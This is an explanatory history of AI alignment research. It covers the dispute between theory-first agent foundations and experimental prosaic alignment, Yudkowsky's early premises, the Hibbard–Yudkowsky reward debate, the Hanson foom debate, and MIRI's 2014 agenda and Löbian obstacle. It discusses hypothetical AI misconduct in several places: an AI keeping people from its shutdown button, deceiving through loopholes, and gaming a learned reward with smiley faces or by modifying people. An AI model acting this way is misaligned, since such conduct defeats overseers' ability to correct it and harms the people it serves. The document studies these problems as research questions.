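# Founding Assumptions and Neglected Approaches in the History of AI Alignment Research

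## What counts as neglecting a research approach

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A handful of people began working on it around 2000, and the largest AI companies now have teams working on it. Researchers have never agreed on how to solve it. Some want a mathematical theory of goals and choice before anyone builds a powerful system, while others prefer to train and test existing systems. Both camps chose their research partly because of beliefs their founders shared about what AI would be like and what good research looks like. People in each camp have since accused the other of ignoring the work that mattered.

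### Two accounts of the same history

One criticism of the field is that it waited too long to experiment on real neural networks, the learning programs behind most current AI. The bluntest version is a comment on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field argues in public, whose author calls the delay the field's greatest epistemic failure. On this view, the early case for danger from AI rested on rough analogies, above all with evolution, and on simplifying assumptions, such as an AI with unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between its own reasoning and the outside world. The neural networks that began to succeed at one task after another in the mid-2010s did not fit these assumptions. They run on finite computing power, researchers can probe and alter their insides, and the mathematics of ideal choice describes their behaviour badly. Many researchers still stuck to theory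 for years. The commenter suspects that speculation is more fun than running experiments, and that people drawn into the field by game-theoretic arguments did not want to conclude that they had wasted their time. The commenter also admits to having stayed with theory too long because it was fun.

The other account describes the opposite mistake, made later. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argues that alignment researchers had the better concepts and distorted them to please machine-learning researchers. He reaches the same conclusion in his longer history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026). His example is "goal misgeneralization", a phrase researchers use for a system that behaves well in training and then pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The phrase suggests that the training examples pick out one correct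 goal, which the system missed. Ngo thinks the difficulty is that "correct" has no clear meaning there. He now places much less value on such efforts, including one of his own papers, which tried to put the alignment problem into the language of deep learning.

John Wentworth makes a harsher complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the post that the LessWrong comment was replying to. He thinks most of the field works on problems because they are easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight although he lost them in the park.

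Everyone in this dispute accepts that theory came first and experiments later, but they disagree about which of the two the field neglected. They may also mean different things by "alignment". Another reader replied to the LessWrong comment that the word now covers both keeping a chatbot from insulting its user and making sure that an AI able to outsmart everyone does not kill them. Progress on the first problem may do little for the second, so anyone who claims that the field neglected an approach should say which problem it would have helped to solve.

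### The approaches in dispute

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, and measures the error, which is how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network performs the task. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they have to find out afterwards what rules the network has learned. A large language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text.

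Predicting text does not by itself make a model helpful, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds another stage of training. People judge a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first, which learns to produce outputs that score well. Researchers tried the method on simple agents in toy environments before they applied it to language models, as Ngo recounts in the second part of *What just happened?*. The method is limited because it rewards what people approve of, and people approve of some things they would reject if they understood them better.

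Agent foundations is mathematical research on ideal reasoning, choice and goals, which its practitioners intend to come before the building of safe AI. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's *Principia* and argues for starting with theory because people may get only one chance to build powerful AI safely, so they may not be able to rely on trial and error. The essay *Agent foundations* defends this approach by citing Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in the 1930s without running experiments on computers.

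Work on the approach was centred at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the first organisation devoted to the alignment problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. MIRI no longer focuses on this approach, having announced a move from technical research to public communication and policy (MIRI, 2024).

Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with known methods, such as neural networks, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. The name comes from Paul Christiano, who had written agent foundations papers before he developed the idea in the 2010s. It led to the experimental consensus, the now dominant view that the best way to advance alignment is to train, test and inspect current models.

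### Why an approach goes unpursued

A gap in a group's publications does not show why the group published nothing on an approach. The group may have examined the approach and rejected it on its merits, never thought of it, lacked the means to pursue it, or seen that others were already doing the work.

The debate over prosaic alignment included most of these cases. According to Ngo, some of Christiano's opponents held that aligning an AI built with known methods was probably infeasible. They rejected the approach with an argument that others can still assess. Other opponents claimed that researchers lacked the means, because nobody could do meaningful work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Ngo adds an option that he believes both Christiano and MIRI overlooked, in which engineers build an AI without any theory of intelligence and researchers then use such a theory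 to align it. If he is right, nobody had proposed this option for others to reject.

The best defence of the early theorists is that they lacked the means to run the most striking experiments. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, argues that alignment theory came before experiments could test it, and that the strongest evidence for the theory had to wait for the language models of 2024 and after, whose written reasoning researchers can follow. Nobody could have run experiments on such models in 2008, whatever they believed about neural networks. Smaller experiments on the networks of the day might still have taught them something, though.

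An institute may publish nothing on a subject because it thinks the subject is worthless, or because it has a small staff and leaves a crowded subject to universities. It is easy to mistake the second reason for the first.

In practice, the reasons for neglecting an approach can be hard to separate. Rif Saurous, a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, describes such a case in a note reproduced in Ngo's *What just happened?*. The laboratory more or less explicitly dismissed neural networks as the way forward. Its members knew Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of the method, and had seen his results, but whenever they tried to reproduce them, their networks failed to train. They fell back on methods that had a tidier theory and were easier to train, and treated each advantage as support for the other. About ten years later, faster chips arrived and other groups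 proved them wrong. Saurous remembers both the laboratory's arguments and its failed training runs. A historian with a record of only one would attribute the neglect either to theoretical prejudice or to a shortage of skill and equipment.

### The four tests

A neglected hypothesis is an approach or claim that passes four tests:

1. The idea was available and workable at the time.
2. Researchers set it aside because of an assumption they shared.
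3. The field as a whole did less work on it as a result.
4. Later evidence supported it.

An approach counts as neglected only if the idea was both available and workable at the time. Otherwise, every research group could be blamed for failing to foresee the future. An idea can be available long before it is workable. For example, the statistician Leo Breiman asked in print in 1995 why neural networks with very many weights do not overfit (merely memorise their examples). Anybody could have read the question, but few people could then train networks well enough to pursue it, as the MIT laboratory found.

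Requiring a shared assumption distinguishes a bias in the field from ordinary error. Researchers reject good ideas all the time, and in a varied field someone else usually picks them up. When founders hire and fund people who think as they do, there may be no one else to do so. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher whom MIRI once supported, wrote in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* that the institute suffered from founder effects, an echo chamber and too little engagement with earlier research. She still thinks the broad aims of agent foundations are essential, but observed that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people took it to mean that every approach of that kind was doomed. If so, the rest of the field adopted one institute's verdict without any new argument, and the same deference that may once have kept people away from experiments later kept them away from theory.

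Critics most often overlook the effect on the field's total work. Suppose that in 2010 an institute with five researchers declares that the mistakes of translation programs can teach nobody anything about AI safety, and that by 2020 the study of such mistakes turns out to be essential. Suppose also that forty people at universities, who had never heard of the institute, studied those mistakes throughout the decade. They put in 400 person-years, to which the institute's staff could have added 50. The institute was wrong, and the field lost a ninth of the work it might have had. Now suppose instead that a foundation trusted the institute and stopped funding thirty of the forty, who moved to other work. The field then lost 350 of the 450 person-years. The declaration and the later discovery are the same in both versions, so a critic who looks only at those cannot tell one institute's mistake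 from neglect by the field.

Work counts toward the total for an approach only so far as its results helped with an alignment question. Universities and companies trained neural networks all through the years when MIRI did not, but mostly to make them more capable. By this measure, an approach can be popular in machine learning and still have received almost no work in alignment.

Judging whether an approach was neglected requires later evidence, because most abandoned ideas deserved to be abandoned. But researchers disagree about what counts as evidence. Optimists expect methods that align today's models to work on much stronger ones, with repairs at most. The most pessimistic researchers think success today is almost no evidence about systems that can deceive or overpower the people testing them. Experiments on current models can therefore directly support claims about those models, but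 extending the claims to stronger systems requires a separate argument. This applies whether the evidence favours the early theorists or counts against them.

### Candidates from the present

When the field is passing over an approach now, there is no later evidence to judge by, so the test is whether the case against the approach rests on existing evidence or only on a shared assumption. Evidence would be an experiment that came out badly, a proof that the method cannot work, or a record of serious attempts that failed. The claims that only work on current models makes progress and that nothing learned from current models will carry over are both assumptions until someone supports them.

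The popularity of a research approach is weak evidence of whether it matters. Wentworth explains why in *The Field of AI Alignment* with two imaginary newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob takes an easier one, produces modest results and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most researchers will be working on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could still be the right ones. In the discussion of the piece, the researcher Leo Gao replied with an example from the history of language models. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed the company's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably such models improve with size, data and computing power. Both turned out to be central. Gao's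 example is evidence against treating experts' indifference as a refutation, and equally against Wentworth's confidence that he can recognise irrelevant work when he sees it.

Some charges of neglect are hard to test. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that current research proposals neglect the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new domains but its alignment does not. No experiment can yet show how a system behaves after such a turn, so Soares and the critics who dismiss his worry because nobody has observed it are both relying on assumptions about how AI will develop. Other disputes are easier to decide. In the discussion under *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, one participant dismissed research on personas, the characters that a language model has learned to imitate, as a set of unfalsifiable stories. Another guessed that the idea had helped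 to guide experiments on how training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Such experiments can come out either way, so the objection can be judged by what they found and whether the idea predicted it.

When an approach has produced few results, the effort spent on it also matters. Sceptics of agent foundations say that little has come of it. One participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* answers that only a few people have ever seriously tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence, a tiny effort compared with what engineers have spent on improving neural networks. This is a fair point, but it could excuse any unpopular idea. A weak case against an approach is not evidence for it. To count as neglected today, an approach must still be workable, so its supporters should be able to name a first piece of work that someone could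 do now and a result that would count against the approach.

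## What the first alignment researchers assumed about AI, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute had very little to build on when it began. Yudkowsky, its founder, gave his best-known early statement of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) said he had to rely on his own analysis because he could find no major works on the subject to cite. The institute's early view of AI was therefore largely his own, and he revised it several times.

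Yudkowsky did not yet believe in 2000 that AI was dangerous, according to a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later debate about the institute's plan to build a safe AI itself. He soon changed his mind. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a nearly book-length design for a benevolent AI. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dated another change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. In a 2006 exchange with Bill Hibbard, a critic at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the 2001 text that he would still call correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods.

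### Five premises

Yudkowsky did not present his case as a numbered argument, but his writing from 2001 to 2008 supports this reconstruction:

1. A powerful AI will be safe only if its designers give it an explicit goal that stays the same as the AI changes.
2. Designers can do this only if they understand how the AI thinks.
3. They cannot add safety to a finished design that ignored it.
4. An AI that improves itself may pass human ability very quickly, leaving little time to correct mistakes.
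5. A small team should therefore work out the theory before anyone builds the AI.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that safety had to come from the AI's own goals. He rejected any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. The goals had to be explicit, but they could not be just a list of rules, because he wanted the AI to act well in situations its programmers had never considered, and even when they were wrong about what was good. By his 2008 chapter, he also required the AI to preserve its goal precisely each of the many times it rewrote itself.

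Yudkowsky supported the second premise with a result from the theory of computation, that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program computes, even whether it multiplies two numbers. Engineers nevertheless build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer needs to know that one particular bridge will carry a 30-ton truck, not whether every possible structure would. The argument falls short of the premise because it rules out a method that works on every program but leaves open how much testing and partial inspection could establish about a particular one.

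Yudkowsky was confident that people could understand intelligence. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a blog post from December 2008, he pointed out that stars, chemistry and life had all once seemed mysterious. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument using vitalism, the abandoned belief that chemistry could never explain life.

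The third premise reached a wide audience. According to the article *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Yudkowsky in their leading AI textbook with the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start. Their version is milder than his because they expect designs to contain flaws and recommend checks and balances.

The idea of rapid self-improvement was much older than the institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further improvements. *Creating Friendly AI* adds that transistors are faster than neurons and that an AI can acquire more hardware.

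The fifth premise does not quite follow from the other four, which support doing theory first but do not explain why the team should be small. Yudkowsky justified the small team with a belief about how science advances. He wrote in the 2008 chapter that he would be glad if more people and money could solve the problem, but he doubted it because he believed that a field that receives too much money before it is ready tends to produce false solutions.

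### How neural networks fared by these premises

Yudkowsky discussed two existing techniques in the chapter, and each fails at least one premise. Neural networks fail the second because, he wrote, they are opaque and "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". They also fail the third, because the people who perfected them were not thinking about long-term safety. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, fails the first because the code it produces usually does what its designers ask under the conditions they test, but may also do something else.

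He feared that the world would end up with mature, powerful techniques that together produced an unsafe AI, and that nobody could use to build a safe one without redoing thirty years of work. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which old software needed costly repairs because it stored years as two digits.

Yudkowsky offered no experiment in that passage to support the empirical claim that networks would stay opaque. In another post from 2008, about the rivalry between neural networks and AI based on logic, he suggested the opposite. He called a network more analysable than a typical logic program because the network does its work on a chip, where a researcher can look at it, while much of the real thinking in a logic program has already happened in the head of the person who typed in the facts. He had noticed what makes interpretability research possible, but he did not propose a research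 programme based on it.

### Did Yudkowsky predict that neural networks would fail?

Readers still disagree about the 2008 posts. One critic on LessWrong called them "a substantial misprediction for an intelligence researcher in 2008", but later edited the comment to show more clearly which parts were interpretation. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had said only that resembling the brain was no reason to expect success, and had warned that "opaque capabilities are bad for alignment".

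*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* contains evidence for both readings. It opens with a conversation in which a man asks whether Yudkowsky uses neural networks and praises them for solving problems in ways nobody understands. Yudkowsky replies that not knowing how your AI works is bad, but he does not deny that the networks solve problems. The 2006 draft supports the defender more strongly. In one of its paths to catastrophe, researchers build an intelligent program by piling up working algorithms without deeply understanding how they work together. Someone who thought such methods could not succeed would have had no reason to worry about this.

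But much of the post is about whether people can build AI at all without understanding intelligence. Yudkowsky compares the attempt to building a flying machine when all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. He then lists five proposals for getting AI without insight:

- run the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
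- type in a vast number of common-sense facts
- copy the brain part by part
- evolve an AI by simulated natural selection

He grants that the last two would work, given enough time and resources. He does not grant this of the first, although he allows that in general a belief of this kind is "not necessarily false".

People read the post as a claim about capability even before language models made the question pressing. In December 2012 the forum user MinibearRex reposted it with a summary from the community's wiki: anyone who wants to make progress must truly understand what they are trying to make. A reader objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though people do not understand them.

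One defence of Yudkowsky is that he was dismissing networks that run a fixed algorithm on a large scale, whereas modern networks learn new algorithms during training. But his post on logic and networks clearly explains how training adjusts the weights, so he knew that networks learn. Another defence is that he would have kept quiet about any promise he saw in networks, to avoid speeding up dangerous work. The critic replied that someone with such a secret would more likely have avoided the subject than mocked it.

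Yudkowsky seems to have doubted that neural networks would lead to general intelligence and to have thought it would be dangerous if they did. He gave no date or probability, so his view can't be scored as a forecast. In the post on logic and neural networks, he declined to draw any conclusion from the networks' thirty years without producing real AI, but in a comment on the post he called himself "no fan of neurons".

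Yudkowsky later made only a narrow concession. A defender who followed neural networks at the time writes that Yudkowsky, like most people on the forum, was wrong about the timing and has admitted it. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky said companies scaling up AI would at some point produce something smarter than humanity. He guessed it would take zero to two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He no longer doubted the capability of these systems, but he kept his second premise and called them inscrutable in the same talk.

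### Doubts about neural networks in mainstream AI

Mainstream researchers had been arguing about neural networks since the 1960s, beginning with the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, a simple rule adjusts the weights.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* how little such a device can learn. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, it cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of them is 1. Let its weights be *a* and *b* and its threshold *t*. It must answer no when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must answer yes when only one input is 1, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then also greater than *t*, so the device wrongly answers yes when both inputs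 are 1.

Extra layers do not help if each one only multiplies and adds, because together they are equivalent to a single layer. Layers with a more complicated response can solve the problem, but for years nobody knew how to train them. Backpropagation solved this by working backwards from the output to find each weight's effect on the error. Yudkowsky dated its invention to 1974, seventeen years after the perceptron, and thought that with hindsight it should have taken a few days at most. He used the delay to support his fifth premise, arguing that if such a simple idea took seventeen years, people who expected AI in thirty years had no excuse for postponing the theory of how to make it safe.

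According to Yudkowsky, *Perceptrons* stopped work on neural networks for ten years. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) attributed the stall to competition and hardware instead. Programs that searched through possible solutions step by step improved so fast in the 1960s that they outperformed networks, which also needed more computing power and memory than anyone had. Minsky was not a neutral witness, since he co-wrote *Perceptrons*, but if he was right, much of the early neglect fails the first of the four tests because the idea was not yet workable.

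Minsky still had doubts about neural networks in 1990, when faster computers had revived interest in them. He thought networks were good at recognising patterns but poor at reasoning, and wanted to combine them with programs that manipulate symbols. He complained that researchers in both camps wanted to explain intelligence with a few simple principles, as physicists explain matter, when biology was the better model. The same complaint would apply to the Newton-like theory that agent foundations researchers later hoped to find. The dispute continued in 2008, when a commenter using Minsky's name argued in reply to Yudkowsky's post that networks without feedback loops could not tell one connected shape from several unless they had an enormous number of layers. The commenter also accused network researchers of keeping quiet about such failures.

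By then many machine-learning researchers had moved on to other methods. A reader of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* told Yudkowsky that serious researchers now studied statistical learning directly, and that the "Neural" in the name of their main conference, NIPS, was "just a fossil". Yudkowsky replied that he liked statistical learning because its practitioners could often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. The MIT laboratory described in the previous section, which could not get its networks to train, had reached a similar position a few years earlier.

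Some researchers in this period did take neural networks seriously. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Geoffrey Hinton described a network that learned to compress images of handwritten characters into a narrow middle layer and reconstruct them from it. This training needed no labels, so he could use a great many images. A small network could then learn from labelled examples to identify the characters from the middle layer. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, expected neural networks to reach human level in the mid-2020s. Hibbard wrote in 2001 that many AI researchers were concentrating on neural networks and other learning machines. Most of the evidence for a consensus against networks is recollection, which probably makes opinion look more uniform than it was.

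Other researchers also expected little from neural networks, but the founders' second reason for avoiding them, that opaque methods were unsafe, was much less common. Mainstream researchers who doubted networks because they performed badly had a reason to switch once they performed well, while someone who thought opaque methods unsafe would see better performance as making them more dangerous.

### Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward a machine for human happiness

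The institute also rejected Hibbard's (2001) proposal to make human happiness the reward that learning machines need to reinforce their behaviour. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, he proposed this as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought any set of laws would be ambiguous, and imagined a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes.

Hibbard's plan began with fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine maximising average happiness might kill unhappy people to raise it. He therefore wanted the machine to value each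 person as a mother values each of her children. As in RLHF, which researchers tried on simple agents in 2017, a learned model of human reactions would supply the reward.

Yudkowsky criticized the idea on a mailing list in May 2003, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply. He wrote that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could get its reward from "euphoride", presumably a drug, or from quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category, and whether a superintelligence built on that network would fill the galaxy with such pictures.

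Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that even simple networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also thought the story contradicted itself, because its AI was smart enough to take over the galaxy but could not make that distinction. He had proposed reinforcement learning, which describes a problem without specifying the algorithm, and had never proposed simple neural networks as the basis of intelligence.

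In his June 2006 reply, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but the question was whether it would sort them into "good" and "bad" as Hibbard wanted. A machine might be trained on smiling people, labelled good, and on dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled bad. When it later meets smiley faces, a rule that counts them as good and a rule that counts them as bad both fit every training example.

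Labelled examples can leave a machine many possible ways to classify new cases. A grid of nine black or white squares can show 512 different pictures, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort those pictures into good and bad. A hundred labelled examples still leave 2⁴¹² ways that fit. The machine's learning method determines which one it adopts, so its designers need to understand that method. Yudkowsky mentioned a story about an army network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days, though he warned in his chapter that the story may be apocryphal.

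Hibbard replied that people agree on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if rewarded for doing so. He had already abandoned hard-wiring in a 2004 paper, which proposed a machine that would keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward, and then act to produce happiness as it understood it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could fill the world with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

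Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails against his 2001 design. In that design, engineers freeze a simple recogniser before they build the intelligent machine, so the intelligent machine can distinguish a smiley face from a person and still receive a reward for making one. Hibbard's partial answer was that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than people. But a recogniser that is accurate on ordinary faces may still misjudge objects that a powerful machine makes to score well. The charge is stronger against the 2004 design, whose recogniser improves with the machine, although the machine might still manufacture agreement.

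Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much certainty to demand. Hibbard did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever. He thought making friendliness "more likely" was about the best anyone could do, which would not satisfy Yudkowsky's first premise.

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a different mistake from the one about smiley faces. He now thought the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This resembles the drug scenario in Yudkowsky's 2003 message. Hibbard credited later work by Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey for the general problem.

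Hibbard's proposal is a weak example of a neglected approach. The idea was available in 2001, but he wrote in 2006 that the algorithms it needed were still unknown, so only small versions were workable. Yudkowsky rejected it with an argument about what training examples can settle, which did not depend on the institute's preference for theory. Hibbard continued despite the criticism and published versions of the idea in 2004 and 2008. A more plausible criticism is that nobody at the institute studied how a learned reward goes wrong in practice, a smaller question that a modest experiment might have begun to answer.

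### Robin Hanson on the speed of self-improvement

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the most sustained challenge to the fourth premise when he debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. The institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means an AI's very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began with tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes the tools in a set improve one another, and progress speeds up for a while. Such bursts usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that planned to improve its tools in secret until it could take over most industries, and to consider what evidence would persuade them to invest in it.

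Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people used them. Yet the team did not become extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He added that information about new methods leaks to competitors, which keeps any one group from getting far ahead.

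Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that decide how far a leader can pull ahead, but added one he considered especially important: how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. On this view, a better computer mouse doesn't improve the engineer's brain, but an AI that improves its own reasoning gets better at making the next improvement. In the comments on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Hanson wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone who counts on great insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI would need. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon people will find them.

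Much of the case for a small team working in advance depends on who was right. If AI improves gradually, through many small discoveries that spread between groups, researchers can correct mistakes as they go, and those working with real systems will probably learn the most about safety. Later evidence about the pace of AI progress bears on this, but in 2008 both men could do little more than compare historical examples. Hanson's side of the argument did not lead him to neural networks either. One of his posts in the debate, "I Heart Cyc", is named after a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand.

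## The agent foundations agenda and its outside critics, 2012 to 2017

The Singularity Institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013 and turned to full-time technical research. Until then it had mostly written about the dangers of AI, tried to influence intellectuals and helped run a conference, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later paid for much of its work. Outsiders could now assess its mathematical results, and several doubted that these would make AI safer.

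### The problems in the 2014 agenda

MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make the AI help its programmers correct their mistakes. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), listed six supporting papers. In 2016 MIRI changed the agenda's title to begin with "agent foundations", which distinguished it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that was to take up about half of the institute's research time, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016).

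Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could in principle work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated contraption that sends a ball out through one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which contraption is in the box can use ordinary probability theory to bet on the chutes. But the theory does not cover someone who has the blueprint but has not had time to trace the ball's path, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. An AI would be in the same position whenever it predicted how a plan would turn out or what a piece of software would do. MIRI wanted a theory of how to guess well in such cases, so that designers could tell whether to trust an AI's predictions. An earlier attempt by Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of starting probabilities for mathematical sentences,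 but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate it.

The work on decision theory aimed to ensure that an AI would make good choices, especially when people or other machines can predict what it will do. Suppose an AI plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed, since neither player can affect the other. Defecting then gains a point whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1. But the copies always choose alike, so the only possible results are 2 points each or 1 point each, and cooperating is better. To reason this way, an AI has to work out what would follow if its own program produced an output that it does not in fact produce. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to do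 this, particularly when the other player is only similar and makes the same choice, say, 98% of the time.

An AI that builds a more intelligent successor cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. MIRI called reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. A theory of Vingean reflection would help an AI avoid introducing or passing on a dangerous flaw when it rewrites itself.

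Corrigibility means accepting correction. MIRI's test case was an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose the AI expects to gain 10 units of value by finishing its task. If shutting down on command is worth less than 10, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth more, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed adjusting the values so that they always match, which he called utility indifference. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution. An indifferent AI has no reason to keep the button working, for instance. They also expected penalties for deception to fail, because an AI could obey the letter of any definition of "deception" while misleading people.

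Value learning deals with the goals themselves. An AI told to cure cancer might kidnap test subjects, because nobody can write down everything the instruction leaves unsaid. An AI could also understand what its designers meant and still not act on it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Soares and Fallenstein proposed that an AI should learn values from examples. But they shared Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard that the same examples can fit more than one rule, so they wanted a system that identifies ambiguities in its examples and asks its operators about them.

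### Why a proof-based AI cannot trust its own logic

The best-known problem MIRI studied is how an AI can trust a successor it builds. Suppose an AI acts only after it has proved, in a formal system of logic T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. Because it cannot list the successor's future actions, it needs a general argument that any action the successor takes will be safe, since the successor will act only on a proof in T that the action is safe. For each action, this argument depends on the principle "if T proves S, then S is true", where S is the sentence "this action is safe".

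The mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove the principle only for those sentences S that T can already prove. His proof starts by assuming that T proves the principle for some S. It then uses Kurt Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves to define L as the sentence "if T proves L, then S is true".

1. T can reason about what would happen if it proved L. It could check that proof mechanically, so it would also prove the statement "T proves L". Since L says that S follows from this statement, T would then prove S. So T can establish that if T proves L, then T proves S.
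2. By assumption, T also proves that if T proves S, then S is true. Combining this with step 1, T proves that if T proves L, then S is true.
3. That statement is L itself, so T has now proved L.
4. T can check this proof and so establish that T proves L. By step 2, it follows that S is true, and T has proved S.

So the AI can rely on the principle for an action only if it can prove for itself that the action is safe, but the successor was meant to find proofs that the AI had not found. A logic that proved the principle for every sentence would be inconsistent, because the same four steps, with "0 = 1" as S, would prove that 0 = 1. The AI could use a stronger logic than its successor's, since a stronger logic can be used to prove that a weaker one is sound, but then every generation would have to reason with a weaker logic than the last. On LessWrong, an agent that keeps creating similar or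 better versions of itself is called "tiling", and this difficulty is called the "Löbian obstacle".

One objection was that a practical AI would reason with probabilities, so the obstacle might be a quirk of formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein replied that many of the same problems carry over to early versions of probabilistic logic. Yudkowsky was more cautious, telling critics in October 2013 that the obstacle might never arise in a future theory of AI. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to start working on, which he thought was true of almost nothing else in the subject. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics, had misunderstood him to mean that it was a minor obstacle every AI would have to overcome.

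### Problems that unlimited computing power would not solve

Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015. In a post that MIRI (2015) published the following month, he explained that the institute looked for problems nobody could solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". His example was that nobody knew how to write a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even if it could run on a computer the size of Jupiter.

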